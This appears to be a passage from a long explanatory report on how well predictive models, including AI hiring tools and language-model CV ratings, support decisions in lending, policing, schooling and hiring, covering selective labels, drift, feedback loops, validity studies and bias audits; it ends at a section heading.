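### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju and co-authors formalised this problem, known as selective labels, in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports their finding that outcomes from existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about different decisions.

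Suppose 1,000 people with low recorded incomes apply for loans. A loan officer approves 400 of them, and 20 of those default. Most of the 400 have savings that she has seen but that are missing from the model's data. A model trained on these loans predicts that 5% of low-income applicants will default, and it appears well calibrated when back-tested on them. The lender then lets the model approve all 1,000 applicants. If 120 of the other 600 default, the overall default rate is 14%. If the lender earns £600 on each repaid loan and loses £5,400 on each default, it loses an average of £240 per loan.

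The 400 known outcomes are compatible with any overall default rate from 2% (if all the refused applicants would have repaid) to 62% (if none would have). A narrower estimate needs an assumption, usually that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded facts. That assumption is false here because the officer also looked at applicants' savings, which were not recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded knowledge leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. More data of the same kind may not help, because people whom experts readily screen out never enter the labelled data, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

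If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, it can compare strict and lenient officers to estimate how often some of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. For example, a strict officer might approve 400 of 1,000 applicants and see 20 defaults, while a more lenient one approves 700 of a similar 1,000 and sees 65. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 300 loans led to 45 more defaults, a rate of 15%. The lender still learns nothing about the 300 applicants whom both would refuse.

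A more direct test is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. With a default rate of 20%, each of these loans loses £600 on average, so a sample of 100 costs about £60,000. Many lenders will prefer to estimate the missing outcomes statistically, a method called reject inference. A court has less freedom to experiment. If a judge detains a defendant, the court can't observe whether he would have failed to appear, a difficulty that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

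### Drift

A model can also become less accurate because conditions change after its data were collected, which is called drift. Sometimes the cases change, as when a lender starts advertising to students and gets applicants unlike those in its records. In other cases, the applicants look the same, but the link between their finances and the chance of default changes. After a rise in interest rates, for example, people with the same incomes and debts default more often. The model might still rank them correctly by risk but give them all too low a probability of default.

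Moving a model to another place can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions about release before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate the error. Suppose 10% of defendants in the training data reoffended violently but only 1% do in the new county, and the recorded facts have the same distribution as before among reoffenders and among everyone else. The predicted odds are then eleven times too high for every defendant. A score of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, but the correct odds are 3 to 77, a risk of about 4%. A judge who detains everyone with a score above 20% would detain some people whose risk is only 2% or 3%.

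Developers can look for drift by training models on older records and testing them separately on each later quarter. A steady decline in accuracy is a bad sign, but stable accuracy is evidence only about the changes that happened in those years. Upstart, a US lending company that uses machine learning, gives "no assurance" that its models will stay accurate in adverse economic conditions. Because a loan may take years to default, a lender that monitors only outcomes will notice some changes very late.

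### Predictions that change the outcome

A decision based on a prediction may affect whether the prediction comes true. A hospital model predicted a low risk of readmission for asthma patients because doctors had tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Sending them home because of that prediction would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low.

In lending, a high score can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose that a group of borrowers has a 5% risk at the basic rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point through the surcharge:

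$$r(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p$$

where $p$ is the score and $r$ the default rate that results. The lender starts with a score of 5%, charges for it, and observes 7.5% defaults. It retrains, predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%. After more rounds both numbers settle at 10%. The score is now perfectly calibrated, but the default rate is twice what it would have been without the surcharge.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and co-authors with formalising this in 2020 as *performative prediction*. The end point, where predictions agree with the outcomes that result from acting on them, is called *performative stability*. Stable predictions can still be less accurate than other predictions would be. In the lending example, the Brier score at the stable point is 0.09, but predicting zero for everybody, and therefore charging no surcharge, would lower the error to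 0.05. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can even be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the largest possible error on them.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 employees as likely to quit and managers persuade them all to stay. The records then show 100 false alarms, and retraining the model on those records leads it to rate similar people as unlikely to leave. An ordinary back-test can't separate a useful warning from a wrong one. To tell them apart, the employer would have to ignore the scores for a randomly chosen part of its staff and compare how many people leave in each group.

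### Patrols that follow their own records

Crime prediction can have three problems at once, because recorded crime can be a poor stand-in for actual crime, labels can be selective, and predictions can affect the evidence used to make later ones. In a 2016 simulation, Lum and Isaac applied PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will happen, to drug crime in Oakland, California. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they fed discovered crimes back into the system, PredPol repeatedly sent officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated crime rate.

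Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why with a model of one officer and two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer goes to a district with a probability equal to its share of past crime records. If she discovers a crime, she adds a record there. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of records so far, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. Then

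$$P(\text{the next record comes from A}) = \frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

If the method learned the true crime rates, this formula would contain only the $\lambda$'s. It also contains the $n$'s because the officer's destination depends on old records, and she finds crime only where she goes. If both districts have equal crime but A starts with 60% of the records, the next record has a 60% chance of coming from A, and the officer never collects the evidence that would correct the imbalance.

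If the rates differ, so that a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all her time in B. This is a mathematical limit, and with rates this close she would approach it extremely slowly. If each district starts with 100 records, B would have twice as many as A only after roughly 300,000 recorded crimes.

Larger differences in crime rates between districts skew patrols faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each record also had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, to imitate a system that uses recent data. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first district, but the simulated patrols ended up spending all of their time there.

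Crimes that residents report make a large difference because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report at the true rate, the paper's formula gives the first district a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 57%. The assumption about residents is optimistic, since reporting varies by area and type of crime. In separate one-year simulations with PredPol's prediction model, the feedback loop persisted even when residents reported many crimes.

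The paper proposes discarding crime records in proportion to patrol time. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. This leaves $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ of A's rate and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ of B's, so the comparison is fair. A police force could check for such a loop by sending a few patrols to random districts and comparing discoveries per visit, since total records would mostly reflect where officers had been.

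### Limits in the data

Some predictions are poor because the available facts contain little information about the outcome. If an employer's records can only divide its staff into two equal halves, one with a 5% chance of resigning this year and the other with a 15% chance, the best possible model gives everyone one of those two probabilities. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.64. A more complex model can't do better, because the events that lead some people in each half to resign, such as a partner's new job or a quarrel at work, are missing from the records or haven't happened yet.

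In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, research teams competed to predict life outcomes, including eviction and job loss, for families in a long-running survey. Even the best entries were not very accurate. In criminal justice, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which a simple model with two facts about a defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. When extra facts and complexity add so little, the predictions are probably limited by a lack of relevant information.

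The Challenge predates today's large language models, which might extract more information from interviews and case notes. But they can't use events that haven't happened yet, and the small ones that AlMarri et al. tested on loans did worse than a conventional model. An organisation can test whether more data or a more complex model improves accuracy by comparing a simple formula with more complex models as it adds data. If accuracy levels off below what the decision requires, another model of the same records is unlikely to help.

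Some life outcomes are easier to predict than those in the Challenge. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines a system that estimates whether pupils will graduate from high school on time. Its AUC was 0.80 for about 215,000 pupils. Around 97% of the pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, but so did most of those it labelled high-risk (just under 70%).

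### An accurate warning with no proven benefit

Wisconsin introduced the system in 2012 to tell schools which pupils needed help. To find out whether the high-risk label made a difference, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the threshold for receiving it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The system adds a small margin to each pupil's estimated probability of graduating and labels the pupil high-risk if the result is below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically the same, but only those at 0.784 get priority for tutoring or counselling. If graduation rates jump at the threshold, the label probably caused the jump.

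Among 1,888 pupils close to the threshold, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Five points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The estimate applies only near the threshold, and pupils at much higher risk might benefit more or less.

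Randomised trials have not established whether early warning systems help students. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt one. According to Perdomo and colleagues, after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, cites the trial as evidence that such systems can reduce both chronic absence and course failure. One year was also too short to measure any effect on graduation.

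Perdomo and colleagues suggest that Wisconsin's schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. A warning also doesn't show which pupils would respond to help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pupil who is likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring won't keep that pupil in school.

Perdomo and colleagues also found that facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, already identified most of the dropout risk. Adding facts about individual pupils, such as test scores, improved accuracy only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. They argue that directing help to whole schools would raise graduation at least as much as targeting pupils by individual score, for less money. This assumes that help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already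 very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

The scores were also too pessimistic for all pupils, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were at equal risk.

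### Should organisations make decisions this way at all?

Wang and colleagues conclude from problems like these that *predictive optimization* rarely gets the justification it needs. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers hiring and credit scores but not patrol forecasts, which concern places. By the same reasoning, it would also exclude forecasts about pipes and cash flows.

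"Against Predictive Optimization" identifies 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and tests eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, HireVue and Upstart, against seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the measured outcome may be the wrong one, the training data don't match the conditions where the tool is used, social outcomes are hard to predict, and groups with different base rates can't have equal errors on every measure. People also need a way to contest decisions, and explanations and appeals use up much of the time that automation saves. Finally, people can game the predictions, for example by filling their CVs with words from the job advertisement.

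Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases, and argued in their 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" until the developer shows otherwise. In the abstract of the journal version (Wang et al., 2024), they make the less sweeping claim that the problems cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms. Much of the evidence in the draft is partial or circumstantial, including the evidence for all seven objections to Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They attribute this largely to companies' secrecy. They also accept that the burden of proof should be heavier for a court that detains people than for a travel agency that chooses whom to send advertisements.

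One argument for using a model anyway is that an organisation without one still has to decide. Its recruiters also don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. They rely on impressions that may not reflect ability, and their experience goes out of date. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the usual case against human judgement, which is that it is noisy, costly, biased and often arbitrary. By this argument, a model with an AUC of 0.65 may be worth using if the people it replaces would score 0.55.

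The argument is sound, but it needs numbers to support it, and the model doesn't always perform better. In Dressel and Farid's study, people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as the COMPAS model. Wang and colleagues propose alternatives to both models and human judgement, namely simple published rules and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

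The comparison is also hard to make, because selective labels affect it too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may have seen things that the records lack, so the outcomes of the people she released are a biased guide to how a model would have done with the rest. An employer can often do better by having recruiters and the model assess the same applicants independently, hiring some of those on whom they disagree, and following all those hired for a year. The reply therefore doesn't remove the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues place on developers, and a developer who says the model is better than the current decisions should be able to show the comparison.

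## How well do predictions about applicants and employees hold up?

For decades, personnel psychologists have tested hiring methods by scoring people with them and checking whether the higher scorers later do the job better. There are hundreds of such studies of interviews and written tests, but very few of AI hiring tools and apparently none of language models that rate CVs.

### How psychologists validate a hiring method

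The main test is *criterion validity*, the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their job performance, usually a manager's rating:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score, $y_i$ is their rating, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations. People who are above average on both, or below average on both, push $r$ up. When $r$ is 0, the scores don't help to predict ratings, and when it is 1, they predict them perfectly. In a *predictive* study, researchers score applicants and collect ratings after they have worked for a while. A *concurrent* study is quicker because researchers test current employees, who already have ratings.

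Psychologists also accept evidence that doesn't involve performance data. A test has *content validity* if it samples the work itself, as when an applicant for a translation job translates a page. It has *construct validity* if it measures the trait it is meant to measure, so a test of conscientiousness should agree with other tests of conscientiousness and much less with a vocabulary test. A vendor that shows its AI scores interviews much as trained interviewers do has evidence of construct validity, but the interviewers may still be wrong about who will do the job well.

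The correlation a study finds between predictions and job performance is usually lower than the true one, partly because managers' ratings of performance are noisy. To correct for this, psychologists divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, a common estimate, a correlation of 0.25 becomes $0.25/\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.32$.

The other reason is *range restriction*. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants and hires the 500 with the highest scores. It has ratings only for those 500, whose scores are bunched together, with a standard deviation about 60% of that among all applicants. A test with a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants would then show one of only about 0.25 among the people hired. This is the selective-labels problem again, but the employer can often correct for it because it knows the scores of the people it rejected:

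$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2-1)}}$$

where $U$ is the standard deviation among applicants divided by the one among employees. With $U = 1/0.60 = 1.67$, the formula turns 0.25 back into 0.40.

### Why the standard estimates fell

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of validity studies has more than 6,500 citations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that such summaries had substantially overestimated the validity of many selection methods, mainly because they corrected too much for range restriction.

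About 80% of the studies behind these summaries are concurrent, meaning they test employees who were already hired by some other method, such as an interview. Hiring narrows the spread of these employees' test scores only to the extent that the test correlates with that method. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if that correlation is 0.50 or less, and the employer hired more than one in ten applicants, the standard deviation of scores among employees is at least 90% of that among applicants. Correcting for the narrower spread should then raise a correlation of 0.25 between test scores and job performance to no more than about 0.28. Earlier reviewers applied large correction factors from predictive studies to concurrent ones as well, which can raise the same 0.25 to 0.40.

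A follow-up article by the same team, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the old and new estimates side by side. The last column gives the validity that a method should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
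| Biographical questionnaire, weighted by past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The methods that predict best are mostly specific to a job. In a structured interview, for example, every applicant gets the same planned questions about the work. A biographical questionnaire is in effect a small predictive model, since its developers weight each answer by how well it predicted performance in the past. Years of experience, which any CV-screening tool can count, barely predict performance.

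Validity also varies widely between employers. Most structured interviews have a validity between 0.18 and 0.66, partly because some employers design them more carefully than others. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, whose validity is slightly lower on average but higher in the worst case.

The revised estimates lower the validity of combined methods less than that of individual methods. Across all combinations of five common methods, average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. The revision matters more for cognitive tests. Dropping them from a set of six methods reduced validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. A later review of 113 studies from this century found an even lower validity for cognitive tests, 0.23.

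Critics think the new estimates correct too little. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They cite evidence that the standard deviation of cognitive test scores among employees is typically about 70% of that among applicants. They also cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced roughly equal correlations, which would be surprising if restriction were much heavier in one than in the other. They propose estimating the spread among applicants from national test norms, adjusted downwards.

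In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, their reply to an earlier critique, Sackett and his co-authors endorse correction whenever the necessary information exists. Their advice concerned reviews of old studies, which often don't report how the employer chose its staff. The dispute has continued. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, including Oh, argues for keeping the tests.

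Even with the critics' figure of 70% for the spread, the estimate for cognitive tests is well below the 1998 estimate of 0.51. The average uncorrected correlation in the 113 recent studies was 0.16. Correcting it for noisy ratings and then for the spread gives roughly 0.3.

The same question will come up when vendors validate AI tools on a customer's current staff, and both sides expect such studies to become more common. If an employer hired its current staff using an ability test and the new tool is a game that measures ability, range restriction may be severe and a large correction justified. A buyer should therefore ask for the uncorrected correlation, the number of people in the study and the reason for any correction.

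### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means for hiring

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that scores account for, which is only 9% at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4. These percentages make the methods sound almost useless, but an employer will care more about how many good people it hires. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them would do the job well, and the employer hires the 200 with the highest scores. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the results are roughly these:

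| Correlation | AUC | Good hires | Poor hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 134 | 66 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 145 | 55 |
| 0.51 | 0.73 | 157 | 43 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |

At 0.40, the employer makes 45 more good hires than it would by choosing at random, which is very valuable if they stay for years. More than a quarter of its hires still disappoint. It also turns away 355 people who would have done well, although with 500 good applicants for 200 jobs, it had to turn away at least 300.

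The benefit depends on how selective the employer can be. At the same correlation of 0.40, about 81% of hires would be good if the employer took only the top 50 applicants, and 63% if it took the top 500. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies gains little even from the best methods in Sackett's table.

### Scored interviews, CV rankings and resignation forecasts

An AI-scored video interview may use the same questions as a structured interview, but it may not have the same validity of 0.42, because people gave the scores in the older studies. Someone has to check whether an algorithm's scores also predict performance. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues wrote that readers often asked how recorded video interviews and game-based tests compared with older methods, and that there weren't yet enough validity studies to answer.

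Newer research often addresses questions other than whether high scorers do better work. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different interview formats, including recorded audio and video, to study how these formats and AI assessment affect applicants and employers during recruitment. That is useful to an employer choosing a format. Alsayed cites a 2026 article by Stockdale, Hickman and Liu with recommendations for validating interview scores from language models, which could help employers test whether high scorers do better work.

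CV ranking often has a weaker link to performance, because many systems never learn from it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical pipeline, which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Software extracts facts from the CV and the job description, turns each document into a long list of numbers, and compares the two lists. A common comparison is *cosine similarity*:

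$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

where the $a$'s represent the CV and the $b$'s the job description. The result is high when the documents are about similar things. Applicants whose CVs resemble the job description may well be better at the job, but nothing in the formula ensures it.

Other ranking systems learn from what people do on a recruitment platform. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses a model that recommends candidates to its recruiters from a database of over 180,000 CVs. As Kaya and Bogers (2026) explain in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Jobindex trained the model on whether the candidates its recruiters contacted responded positively or negatively to the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. The model therefore learned to predict who would be interested in a job, which helps recruiters but gives employers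 little information about how well someone would do it. In the data Kaya and Bogers analysed, 71% of contacted candidates never replied, so even their interest was often unknown.

Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on recruitment AI in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. They warn that clicks and applications do not separate whether people saw a job, wanted it and were qualified for it. They argue that predicting a platform's records more accurately does not show that a model improves hiring or job performance.

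Results are better for some conventional screening algorithms. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, cite field studies in which such algorithms improved the quality of the applicants whom employers interviewed or hired. These results apply to the particular models and employers studied, and don't show that a language model never trained on hiring outcomes would do as well.

Resignation forecasts should be the easiest of these tools to check, because employers have payroll records of who left and when. But there is little independent evidence about commercial products, and the best-known claim came from a vendor. In 2019 Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, said her company's AI could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were about to quit. That figure means very little without the base rate, the precision and a test on later data, because if 5% of employees quit,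 a forecast that nobody will leave is also 95% accurate.

### Language models that rate CVs

Independent researchers find it hard to test how well these models' ratings predict job performance, because they usually work with invented or public CVs and have no performance records. Employers and vendors have these records, but they also have an interest in the result.

The independent studies can still show whether ratings are consistent enough to be useful. In Webster's test of free chatbots from 2025, three models had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.90 over three runs, most of the others were between 0.75 and 0.90, and a few were clearly worse. Random variation between runs limits validity. If a perfectly consistent rating would correlate at 0.40 with performance, one with a reliability of 0.60 can reach only $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.60}$, or about 0.31. At a reliability of 0.90 the loss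 is small, so the more consistent models meet this first requirement.

Inconsistent decisions can also go unnoticed if an employer checks only its pass rate. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares ordinary screening, in which a model judges each CV once, with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. The two procedures could pass similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some of the choices that only one procedure made changed when the researchers reran it. The CVs were constructed and the employer's agent saw only the public job advertisement, so the experiment can't show which procedure chose better people.

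Researchers test for group differences by giving a model the same CV under different names. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had several models from 2024 score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that these gaps could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Newer models may behave differently, so an employer would have to repeat the test on the model it uses. Even if names don't affect the scores, the scores may still fail to predict who will be good at the job.

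None of these studies followed the candidates into a job. No published study appears to show whether people whose CVs a language model rates highly perform better at work. A large employer could run one fairly cheaply by having the model rate the original applications of several hundred past hires and comparing the ratings with their performance. A hundred people would be too few, because if the correlation were 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.38. With 400 people it would run from 0.10 to 0.29. The employer should also check whether years of experience or an existing test would have predicted performance just as well.

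### An experiment with AI interviewers

The strongest recent evidence about language models in hiring concerns interviewing applicants rather than making predictions about them. Between March and June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI voice agent that interviewed applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires for large American and European companies. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

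The experiment randomly assigned 67,056 applications to three groups. Human recruiters were to interview 13,557 applicants, the AI agent was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. Both used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask their own follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview recording, transcript and test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

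| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people still employed after a month (95% interval roughly four to twelve). When asked to predict the results, 48% of the firm's recruiters expected lower retention with AI interviews and only 13% expected higher retention.

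The extra retention came from more people starting, not from new employees staying longer. Of those who started, 82.0% in the human group and 81.9% in the AI group were still there after a month. Recruiters therefore made more offers without hiring people who left sooner, which is good for the firm but doesn't show that recruiters had become better at telling who would stay.

Transcripts suggest why recruiters made more offers after AI interviews. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human interviewers more often stopped early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected more of the information that recruiters use, and the result fits the older finding that structured interviews work better than unstructured ones. However, the recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and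 in the human group they had conducted the interviews themselves. They may have been kinder to applicants they hadn't met. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, says the AI agents detect relevant signals better than people do, but in this experiment the agents collected the signals and the recruiters judged them.

Applicants refused to continue with a machine in 5% of the AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, which offsets some of the time saved. Applicants were mostly content. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and in a survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by humans. Only 14% of those invited completed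 the survey, so the rest may have felt differently.

One month is a short time to judge an employee, even in an industry with high annual turnover. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in the abstract of their latest version that the productivity of the people hired did not decline, which makes it less likely that recruiters merely lowered their standards. The study is reasonably, though not completely, independent of PSG, which supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. The applicants were also seeking entry-level call-centre work, where speaking well in an interview is close to a sample of the job, so the results might not apply to engineers or nurses.

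### The impact ratio

Much of the testing that employers publish measures group differences in selection rather than validity. The usual measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 120 of 400 men (30%) and 55 of 250 women (22%), the impact ratio for women is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Passing five more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule comes from American practice and may not suit other countries.

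A method can predict performance and still have a low impact ratio. In the data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White test-takers score higher than Black test-takers on average, by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests and 0.23 on structured interviews. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, and an employer sets a cutoff that 20% of White applicants pass. About 5% of Black applicants would pass the cognitive test, an impact ratio of 0.26, and 14% would pass the interview, a ratio of 0.71. Structured interviews also predict performance better, so an employer that relies on a cognitive test alone could improve both its predictions and its impact ratio by switching to them.

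At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers compared the gender fairness of candidate lists, using a related measure that takes qualifications into account. The lists from recruiters' own searches were fairer than the AI's recommendations, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, often based on the type of job, so job type may explain some of the difference. One of the researchers works for Jobindex.

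### What New York City's audits measure

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

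The law sets no minimum ratio, so nobody can fail the audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. In practice, a good audit is one in which every ratio is above four-fifths. If a tool gave each applicant a random number, about half of every group would score above the median, so with enough applicants every ratio would be close to 1. The tool would have an excellent audit and a criterion validity of zero. The employer with 200 vacancies would get 100 good hires from it. A structured interview that would have found 145 could have lower ratios in the published summary.

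Impact ratios don't measure outcomes, so the audits also can't show whether a tool wrongly rejects good candidates more often in one group than in another.

Many employers may never commission an audit. The rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, for instance because the score outweighs every other criterion. An employer that believes its recruiters give other information as much weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since an employer without a report might use no such tool or might have decided its tool fell outside the rules.

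In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

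## How do lenders and finance departments validate their models?

Lenders can look up whether a borrower repaid. For decades they have used *scorecards*, which are usually logistic regressions rewritten as points. An applicant might get 25 points for ten years at the same address but 10 points for one year, and the lender adds up the applicant's points for each characteristic. In a common design, every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. If a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, or a 3.2% risk of default, then a score of 620 means odds of 60 to 1, or a 1.6% risk.

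### From sample to approval

Suppose a lender starts building a model for three-year personal loans in January 2026 (the numbers are invented). It must first choose an *outcome window*, the time it gives each borrower to default. Among its older loans, 4% defaulted within 12 months, 7% within 24 months and 7.8% by the end of the three years. With a 12-month window, the lender could use loans made as late as December 2024, but it would miss almost half the defaults. It chooses 24 months, which captures 90% of them, although the newest loans in the sample are then two years old.

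A lender has to decide how to classify borrowers who fell 60 days behind and then caught up. Scorecard developers have often dropped them from the sample as "indeterminate". The remaining cases are clearer, so the model looks better in testing than it will in use, where such borrowers still apply. Whoever tests the model should include these borrowers in the test sample.

The developers train the model on loans from January 2022 to June 2023 and test it on loans from the following six months. They measure how well it ranks borrowers by risk with the AUC or Gini coefficient, and often with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* too. This statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters who score below it and the share of other borrowers who do. If 55% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers score below 580, and the gap is smaller at every other score, the statistic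 is 0.35.

Next comes calibration. Suppose the model gave 2,000 loans a default risk of 4%, so the lender expected 80 defaults, and 100 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers default independently of one another, the number should fall between 63 and 97 about 95% of the time, so 100 suggests that the model's probabilities are too low. But borrowers share an economy. If good and bad years move the group's true default rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

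$$\sqrt{2000\times0.04\times0.96+(2000\times0.01)^2}\approx 22,$$

and the range widens to between 37 and 123. One year's back-test therefore can't tell the lender whether it has a bad model or had a bad year. It needs to compare loans from several years.

If the results are good enough, people who did not build the model review the work, record its limits (such as a sample with only 90 self-employed borrowers) and approve the model for a stated use. A credit committee then sets the threshold.

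### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

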